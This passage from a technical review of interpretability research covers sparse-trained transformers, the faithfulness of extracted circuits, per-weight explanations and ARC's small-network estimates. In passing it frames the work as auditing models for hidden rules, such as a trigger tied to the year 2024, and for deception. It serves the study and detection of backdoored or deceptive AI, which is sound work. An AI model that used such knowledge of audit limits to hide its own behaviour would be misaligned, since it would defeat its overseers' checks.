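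Korznikov and colleagues then looked for circuits in the wide sparse model. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons, out of about 41,000, kept 95 percent of that probability when the researchers set all the others to zero. Setting only those 11 to zero cut the probability to about a fifth. Some of the 11 neurons respond to particular words in the sentence, one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs such as "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" all became much less likely.

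They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and 14 of them yielded a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard. The median size was 12. A person can read circuits this small, but their size is partly due to the model's design, which allows at most 40 neurons in the whole model to be active for each token. Each circuit also explains only one prediction, whereas an explanation of the hunger neuron would have to hold across many new sentences to pass the prediction test.

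The models are very small, and all 35 started from the same random seed. Most of their features concern grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions, so it is unclear whether features for abstract reasoning would separate as cleanly. Mack, Tou and colleagues took a similar approach with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026). They forced the values entering each block of neurons through a much longer list of possible features, only a few of which could be active at once. On several tests, the resulting features did at least as well as those that sparse autoencoders extracted from a dense model. Mack and colleagues estimate that their models with 1.3 billion parameters take 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as dense models of similar ability.

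### Compressing a readable layer

Korznikov and colleagues also compressed a layer that people could read. They chose one of the wide sparse model's five layers, which has 8,192 neurons, and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. This is distillation applied to a single layer. The copy was close, with an error of about 8 percent.

They then measured which neurons in the two layers tended to be active together. The activity associated with each original neuron was concentrated in about 20 neurons of the copy, while about 150 original neurons accounted for 80 percent of the association for each neuron in the copy. These figures are consistent, because spreading each of 8,192 neurons over 20 neurons in a layer an eighth as wide puts about 160 in each. One neuron in the copy had four unrelated functions, including predicting parts of the body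 after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

The figure of 150 is probably too high as a count of separate jobs. Up to eight original neurons are active for each token, so a neuron in the copy may be associated with some of them only because they were active at the same time. The weights provide a separate check, because a neuron that combines many original neurons should have weights that resemble a mixture of theirs. The average similarity was about 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairings. So neurons in the copy do seem to combine many original neurons, though exactly how many is uncertain.

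The experiment is also an unusually direct example of compression moving complexity rather than removing it. The compressed layer does nearly the same job with an eighth as many neurons and weights, but an auditor reading it neuron by neuron would find mixtures of concepts where the original had single concepts.

An auditor might hope to separate the mixtures afterwards with a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues tested this tool on the original sparse layer, where they knew the right answer. Every output of that layer is a sum of at most eight fixed patterns, one for each active neuron, which is exactly the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. Even so, its closest matches to these patterns had an average similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, which is trained to imitate the layer's whole computation instead of only rebuilding its output, reached 0.71. These tools may do worse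 on ordinary dense layers, which may not fit this assumption as well.

### Larger networks are not always easier to read

The evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether larger networks have clearer neurons, as they should if crowding were the whole problem. *Network Dissection* (2017) found that more units matched human concepts after researchers widened one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 256 to 768 units, but some increase is expected with three times as many units. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts the units matched.

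Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a much larger test with people to see whether larger models, which might need less superposition, have clearer units. They compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the larger or newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest.

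The test was also easy, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. Units with one main feature and several weaker ones, like those in the toy networks, would produce this pattern.

These models differed in accuracy as well as size. Accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, and some of the larger networks were more accurate, so they may have had more features to store. The study is therefore good evidence that making a network larger does not by itself make its units clearer, but it does not test what happens when a network does the same job with fewer neurons.

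Comparisons between models also depend on the baseline. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the image-choice task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating example images with nearly uninformative ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, but people scored 60 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could apparently rule out a wrong answer without knowing what the unit detected. In the original study, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 has the larger gain over these baselines, about 26 points compared with 23.

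Colin and colleagues designed new tasks to avoid this problem and tested six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Two of the models had ordinary supervised training and differed in size. People clicked on the right part of a new image more reliably for the larger model, with a score of 86 compared with 80.3 for the smaller one, where chance is 50. Their descriptions of the larger model's features also agreed with one another slightly more, but fitted the images about equally well for both models. This is only one pair, but it doesn't support the idea that the smaller model is easier to understand. Across all six models, interpretability did not correlate with performance on other tasks.

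Neurons can also respond to several features for reasons other than a lack of space. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles in two neurons. If both directions turn by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and there is a neuron available for each feature. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, partly because mixed neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Adding neurons would not necessarily separate these mixtures. This may be one reason the wide dense model in Korznikov and colleagues' test, with 32 times as many neurons per layer as the narrowest, still scored closer to chance than to the model with sparse activity.

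## Do networks trained with few connections yield explanations that are true?

Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could be active at once but left the connections between them dense. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (released in November 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026). Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. Later tests found that circuits like these are not always faithful to how the network works.

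### Training with few connections

The models are transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer carries a list of numbers for each token through its layers, and each place in the list is called a channel. Every layer reads from the channels and adds its results back to them. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layers between them contain neurons, which process each token separately. In a dense transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel.

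Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code mostly as usual, but after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix, regardless of sign, to zero. They began with dense models and tightened the limit over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it becomes useful. The network can therefore adapt its computation to the limit during much of training, whereas pruning a finished network starts from computation that formed without a limit.

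The models also mildly limit activity, allowing about one value in four to be nonzero. One part, a table that adjusts the prediction of the next token based only on the current token, stays dense. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. Its role is easy to state, and with it in place the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

### How the researchers find a circuit

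Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to measure how readable the models were. In each task, a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, the choice is whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, the correct choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The search gives each node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the search freezes the node at its average value over the training text. An optimiser adjusts these numbers together to reduce both task errors and the count of working nodes. The target was a loss of 0.15,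 which means giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86 percent.

The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predict code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Ablating only the few nodes in a sparse circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits met the common standard for faithfulness.

### Closing a quotation

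The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it does the task almost perfectly. It works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, so this layer finds the opening mark and copies its type.
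3. The copied value makes the matching closing mark more likely.

A programmer could have written the same procedure. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Each circuit took one researcher about a day.

An auditor who reads the circuit learns how the model closes strings in prompts like those of the task, but not everything that the circuit's parts do. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other text, and only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data.

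### Counting brackets

In a second task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit has to track how deeply the brackets are nested:

1. Each opening bracket sets three channels, which an attention layer combines into one signal.
2. That layer pays nearly equal attention to every token so far, so its output is the average of the signal over the whole text. The model stores this average in one channel as its measure of depth.
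3. A later attention layer acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

The circuit uses an average where a programmer would use a count. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. One opening bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, and two give 0.1, so the model closes both lists correctly. But two opening brackets among 80 tokens give only 0.025, and the model would treat the nested list as a flat one.

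Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and the complete model did fail in this way. Errors became more common as the value in the depth channel fell. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

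This is a success on the prediction test, because the explanation the researchers worked out on one set of inputs correctly described an unexpected fault on different ones. Finding such faults is a large part of a safety audit's purpose.

This explanation took more simplification than the one for quotation marks. The drawing of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but to produce it Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they judged redundant, and rescaled two values to compensate. The channels they kept have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. They think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without examples of the task. This seriously limits an auditor, because nobody would have written a task for a hidden rule like the one about the year 2024.

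### A larger network with the same number of connections

When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its circuits and its predictions improved.

In this result, the most readable models at a given level of ability were sparse but large, as measured by total parameters. Removing neurons while keeping the same number of connections would have made them less capable and harder to read, which agrees with the evidence from superposition.

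The zeros help partly because a wider network offers more places to put each connection. If 1 weight in 10 is nonzero, recording which ones they are takes about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight, compared with about 11.4 bits if 1 in 1,000 is nonzero. The wider network can therefore store more information in its wiring, where a reader can see it, without adding nonzero weights for the reader to follow. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average.

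Besides circuit size, Gao and colleagues tested readability by forcing each node in a circuit to take one of two values, as if its feature were either present or absent. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones generally performed better under this constraint, although the results were noisy. But among models of equal total size, those with more nonzero weights performed better, the reverse of the result for circuit size. Some nodes need more than two values. The depth channel, for example, has to distinguish text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. For such nodes, a reader has to explain how strongly the node responds as well as when.

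### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits, which handle scattered weights better. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation in even these small models remain unexplained.

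Leo Gao wrote in a post about the work that the expense makes it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. The aim is instead a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

An auditor usually has to examine a dense model that already exists. For this purpose, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". Before each layer, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and another part does the reverse. During training, the computation sometimes starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. Training penalises any difference between the resulting prediction and the dense model's own.

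The researchers then changed features in the sparse model and carried the changes over to the dense one. In a string that began with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's feature for quotation mark type to "single", and the dense model's probability of ending the string with a single mark rose steeply. Changing a feature that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect, making the dense model more likely to write a colon where a new line belonged.

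These tests show that features in the sparse model correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model calculates those features in the same steps. The dense model also had only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridges on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model.

### Circuits that misdescribe the model

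In 2026, Drori repeated the main experiment with models trained on English short stories. On two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun to match a name, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits again looked easy to interpret, and Drori then checked whether they described what the models did.

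One check used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a phrase containing a male name and "when" after one containing a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model does not do, although it needs more nodes.

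Drori also compared the same nodes before and after the search removed everything else. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the circuit, it attended equally to every word, and other nodes compensated by responding only to names. Another node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. A label based on that node's behaviour in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

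The most important check for an auditor used new inputs. Drori used sentences in which one person does something and a second person then urges "him" or "her" to act, with the pronoun referring to the first person. In all the examples used to search for a circuit, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89 percent on such sentences and 81 percent when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

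Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits implemented the wrong rule, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. An auditor who trusted one of these circuits would predict failures that the model does not have, and could reach the opposite conclusion by running the same search from another random start.

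Drori traced part of the problem to a step that rescales a transformer's channels to a standard overall size before the final prediction. Removing most of the nodes to isolate a circuit makes the channel values smaller, so this step magnifies the remaining values. A few nodes that contribute only slightly to the answer in the full model can then determine it in the circuit. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's level, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024.

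Drori concluded that the method of extracting circuits was at fault, and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. The results also do not show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. There is separate evidence for the bracket circuit, since predictions based on it held in the complete model. But Gao and colleagues found that their circuits did much worse on a stricter test, in which each removed node takes values from random passages of training text instead of a fixed average.

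### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights without choosing a task in advance. They delete one weight, leave the rest of the model intact, and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

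To score a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only at the places the rule picks out. If the rule is right, this should repair nearly all the damage. They also restore the weight only at the other places, which should repair almost nothing. Let L be the model's normal loss, L₀ its loss without the weight, L₁ its loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, and L₂ its loss with the weight restored everywhere else:

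- recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L) / (L₀ − L)
- inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.009. Recovery is therefore 0.9 and inverse is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. A rule that applied everywhere would pass without the last condition, even though it would explain nothing.

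The researchers tested each winning rule on text that the language model had not seen. For the strictest result, they scored each rule on ten more samples and counted a weight only if the rule's average score was reliably above the threshold.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
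| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training raised the share of reliably explained weights about sixfold. More of the sparse models' explanations also held on new text, so their advantage does not come from a language model writing rules that fit only one sample.

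Part of the gap may come from the method, because single weights may be the wrong unit to analyze in dense models. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so deleting one usually changes very little, and the method cannot explain an effect too small to measure.

Even in OpenAI's model, most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. About 99 percent of the weights are zero and need no explanation. The method reliably explains about 15 percent of the rest, and roughly a quarter of those with the largest effects. The true share could be higher, because the rules can describe only nearby words, not meanings or anything the model has to remember across a passage. Changing which of four language models wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the models being explained stayed the same.

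A rule that passes the test describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine incoming weights had different rules, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These rules are more precise than the label "digit detector", but they do not explain what the network does with the digits. The method would also tend to miss a hidden rule that ordinary text almost never triggers, because deleting its weights would not change the loss on that text.

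### Making a dense model sparse after training

Since sparse training costs so much, some researchers now look for sparse connections in finished dense models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each dense table of weights W is replaced by two sparse tables, A and B, whose product is close to the original:

W ≈ AB

The step between the two tables, A and B, creates a new set of units. Each one reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so a person can trace its connections. Yan and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights and choose A and B to minimise the error on internal values the model actually produces. Another version uses no data and fits the weights directly.

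The researchers tested the method on one table at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters. At the same accuracy, the circuits needed fewer active connections than those from rival methods, and fitting the tables used less than 1 percent of the data. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they replaced all 48 tables in the attention and neuron layers. The small errors in each table added up, so they then had to retrain the nonzero weights.

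This makes sparse circuits far easier to obtain, but it does not answer Drori's objection. Yan and colleagues judge each circuit by how well it reproduces the behaviour of the sparse replacement, which only approximates the original network. Their main tests also freeze everything outside the circuit at its average, as OpenAI's did.

### What a high score can establish

Research on dense models suggests that the problem goes beyond one search method. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both were right every time.

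Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, but another of their results makes this harder to accept. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about the same as guessing, even though 93 percent of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works differently on its own than it does inside the full model. Either way, finding a circuit with a perfect score was not enough to identify the one mechanism that the model uses.

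What replaces the removed parts also affects which circuit looks best. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit that agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts (or, in the task about years, gave fewer valid answers) got the better score on the usual faithfulness measure. The table shows how often this happened for circuits they made by altering published ones.

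| Task | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives something | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Which year is later | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing documentation for code | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The first method, which uses values from other prompts, has an advantage here because Geng and colleagues also used such values when they measured the circuits' answers. Even with this method, the worse circuit got the better score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs when the circuits were found by four automatic search methods. Using zeros was the worst choice on three of the four tasks, and using averages was the worst on the fourth, so neither Drori's method nor OpenAI's is safe in general.

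*MechRL* (2026) tests whether a circuit contains the parts that people had already identified, whether removing it from the full model destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. Drori's nonsense circuit would fail the second test, because the full model never had the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the problem that swapping the examples for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

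Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set the most demanding test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Removing all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once can hide their effects. If one part adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it. A search that chooses what to delete can exploit such cancellations. The researchers therefore require the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of these parts is removed, and they run a second search for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

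They used this test to train a method that splits a dense model's weights into simple components. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 components in use, of which about 205 mattered for an average token. They then looked for the components that predict a closing angle bracket in a short mathematical expression. Fourteen components were enough when they removed everything else in the ordinary way, but those 14 failed completely when they searched for the most damaging combination. For a similar prediction earlier in the same expression, a circuit chosen under the harder test needed 162 components.

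The full set of components passes the harder test only up to a point. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model's predictions changed more when the search for damage ran for longer. On a scale where 0 means no change, the difference was 0.8 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They do not think a faithful explanation has to survive every possible attack, but how much it should survive is still open.

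## How completely can a network with a few hundred parameters be explained?

Most of the weights in even the sparsest language models remain unexplained. Researchers can test how far explanation can go on much smaller networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Each is trained on a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next larger model it studied closely has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it despite substantial effort.

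### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC requires an explanation of a network to yield a numerical estimate of how often the network is right, deduced from its weights, whereas most explanations are descriptions in words or diagrams. ARC calls this number a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the correct answers.

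ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of the difference. Suppose a function takes n yes-or-no inputs, and a first look at its structure suggests that its average output is 0. A researcher runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because the researcher knows the output for 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and has found nothing in the structure to suggest that the others give 1 too. To justify an estimate of 1, the researcher would have to find out why the output is always 1.

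Mechanistic estimates can also be useless. If a model chooses among ten positions, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10 percent without looking at the weights. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One test compares the estimate's error with that of sampling when both use the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat: for a model that is right 95.3 percent of the time, 10,000 random inputs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC adds noise to the model's weights and averages the squared error over many altered copies.

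The other is surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. A result with a 1 in 2 chance carries one bit of surprise, and one with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance carries k bits. The total includes the surprise in every fact the explanation relies on, plus any surprise left in the model's accuracy given the explanation. If ten weights are all positive, noting each sign separately adds ten bits, while a reason why they must all have the same sign leaves only one. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights.

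### A network with 10 parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller one. It is a recurrent network with two neurons. All the models for this task follow the same equations:

- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0
- scores = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the next number in the list, hₜ holds the neurons' values before the network reads it, and n is the length of the list. W_hi connects the input to the neurons, W_hh connects the neurons' old values to their new ones, and W_oh connects the neurons to the scores. The position with the highest score is the answer. With two neurons and a list of two numbers, these tables hold 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights, and there are no biases.

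A neuron's scale is arbitrary, since doubling its value and halving the weights that read it changes nothing. ARC uses this freedom to set the two input weights to exactly 1 and −1. If the neurons are A and B and the two numbers are x and y, the network computes:

- after reading x: A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(−x)
- after reading y: A′ = ReLU(−aA + bB + y) and B′ = ReLU(cA − dB − y)
- D = sB′ − rA′

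D is the score for the second position minus the score for the first, so it should be positive when y is the smaller number. Training sets the positive numbers a, b, c, d, r and s, where a and d are at most 1 and b and c are at least 1.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand, in which a, b, c and d are all 1 and r and s are both 2. D is then always 2(x − y). For the inputs 3 and 5, A is 3 and B is 0 after the first step, and A′ is 2 and B′ is 0 after the second. D is therefore −4, and the network correctly chooses the first position.

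In the trained version, D has six linear pieces:

| First number | Second number | Neurons on at the end | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | y below ax | B | s(cx − y) |
| x > 0 | y between ax and cx | both | (ra + sc)x − (r + s)y |
| x > 0 | y above cx | A | r(ax − y) |
| x < 0 | y below bx | B | s(dx − y) |
| x < 0 | y between bx and dx | both | (rb + sd)x − (r + s)y |
| x < 0 | y above dx | A | r(bx − y) |

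The network is always right in the four pieces where only one neuron is on. In the first row, for example, y is less than ax and a is at most 1, so y is smaller than x. Since c is at least 1, cx is also larger than y, and D is correctly positive.

The network can make errors only in the two pieces where both neurons are on. It would make none there if the coefficients of x and y were the same size. In the trained network, the two sizes agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so it can be wrong only when x and y are within about 0.05 percent of each other.

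This is enough to calculate the error rate. ARC draws both numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero, so if each pair is a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. In each of the two pieces, the line where D changes sign is about 1/2¹² radians away from the correct line, x = y. The two errors add up to about 1/2¹¹ radians out of a full turn of 2π, so the error rate is about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure such a rare error, while ARC's calculation takes a handful of operations.

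ARC then adds up the surprise:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Whether x or y has the larger coefficient in the 4 pieces with one neuron on | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other 2 pieces | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons adds no bits, because it works for any weights. The four comparisons in the third row could arguably add none either, since they follow from the sizes of a, b, c and d. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that selected the weights, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, but the network passes the tests of reading, prediction and proof, because a person can follow it, the analysis gives the right error rate, and the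 argument covers every pair of numbers.

### Why checking every case stops working

The next model has four neurons and reads three numbers, which takes 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 weights, and it is right 98.5 percent of the time. Each neuron is on or off at each of three steps, so the model has up to 2¹², or 4,096, activation patterns. ARC looked for approximate symmetries, where different parts of the model behave almost alike and one calculation can cover several cases, because it did not think going through the patterns one by one would be an adequate explanation. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it has fully understood this model, but the analysis was good enough to design an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

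The model that ARC could not fully explain has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers as input. Its three matrices hold 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights, and its accuracy is 95.3 percent. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸, far too many to check one by one.

The real number is certainly much smaller. Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb would put it at about 3 × 10¹⁵, although the rule assumes that the weights in different layers are independent, and a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step. A computer checking a billion patterns a second would take about five weeks to check that many. But running the model on 10,000 random inputs takes only about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

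Checking every case does even worse under surprise accounting. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the 432 weights take up fewer than 14,000 bits, and training cannot have put in more optimisation than the weights can hold. If each piece of the explanation added one bit of surprise, the first 14,000 pieces would exceed that limit.

### What ARC found in the 432-parameter model

ARC looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job, and decoded five of the 16. Neurons 2 and 4 work together to keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately as follows:

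- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The sum of the two neurons is the largest number so far, or zero if there have been no positive numbers. At each step, neuron 2 takes over the old maximum and neuron 4 records how far the new number exceeds it. Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair:

- new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)
- new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

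The table follows all four neurons as the network reads 2, 5 and 3.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At the end, neurons 2 and 4 add up to 5, the largest number. Neuron 7 gives the gap between the largest number and the latest one, 5 − 3 = 2. Neuron 6 gives the same gap but leaves out the previous number, 5, when finding the largest. Its value is zero because 3 is the largest of the remaining numbers. Neuron 1 does the same but leaves out the number before the 5 instead.

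These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number reduces the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 percent of the time.

The hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The five decoded neurons have few strong connections, while most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The formulas are approximate, and their errors grow as the analysis reaches more complex neurons. ARC therefore has a readable account of part of the network but no adequate estimate of how often the whole network is right.

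### Attempts by readers

Some readers of ARC's post tried to explain the same model. One found a formula that accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. It uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this formula, and had not yet examined most of the other neurons.

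Another reader, Martin Keane, worked out which ReLUs are on at each step and found that the pattern stays fairly stable after a large number arrives. While the pattern is fixed, every step is linear, so Keane could combine several steps into one. If only a few patterns matter in practice, combining steps could avoid most of the 2¹⁶⁰ cases. Keane also found that the neurons' values trace a spiral over time, which the output weights convert into a position in the list.

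Someone replying to Keane asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights. Keane had observed them by running the model. ARC's research posts up to late September 2026 include no solution.

Other researchers have had more success with a looser standard. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a method that automatically converts a trained recurrent network into Python code, and it worked on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. A person can read and test the code. But a program that always finds the second-largest number would not explain why the 432-parameter network gets it wrong nearly 5 percent of the time.

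### Proofs of accuracy

Proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy is stricter than estimating the accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved such bounds for 151 small transformers that find the largest number in a short list. They designed 102 proof strategies that relied on the network's structure to different degrees.

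There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works, and each additional number in the list makes the proof 64 times as long.

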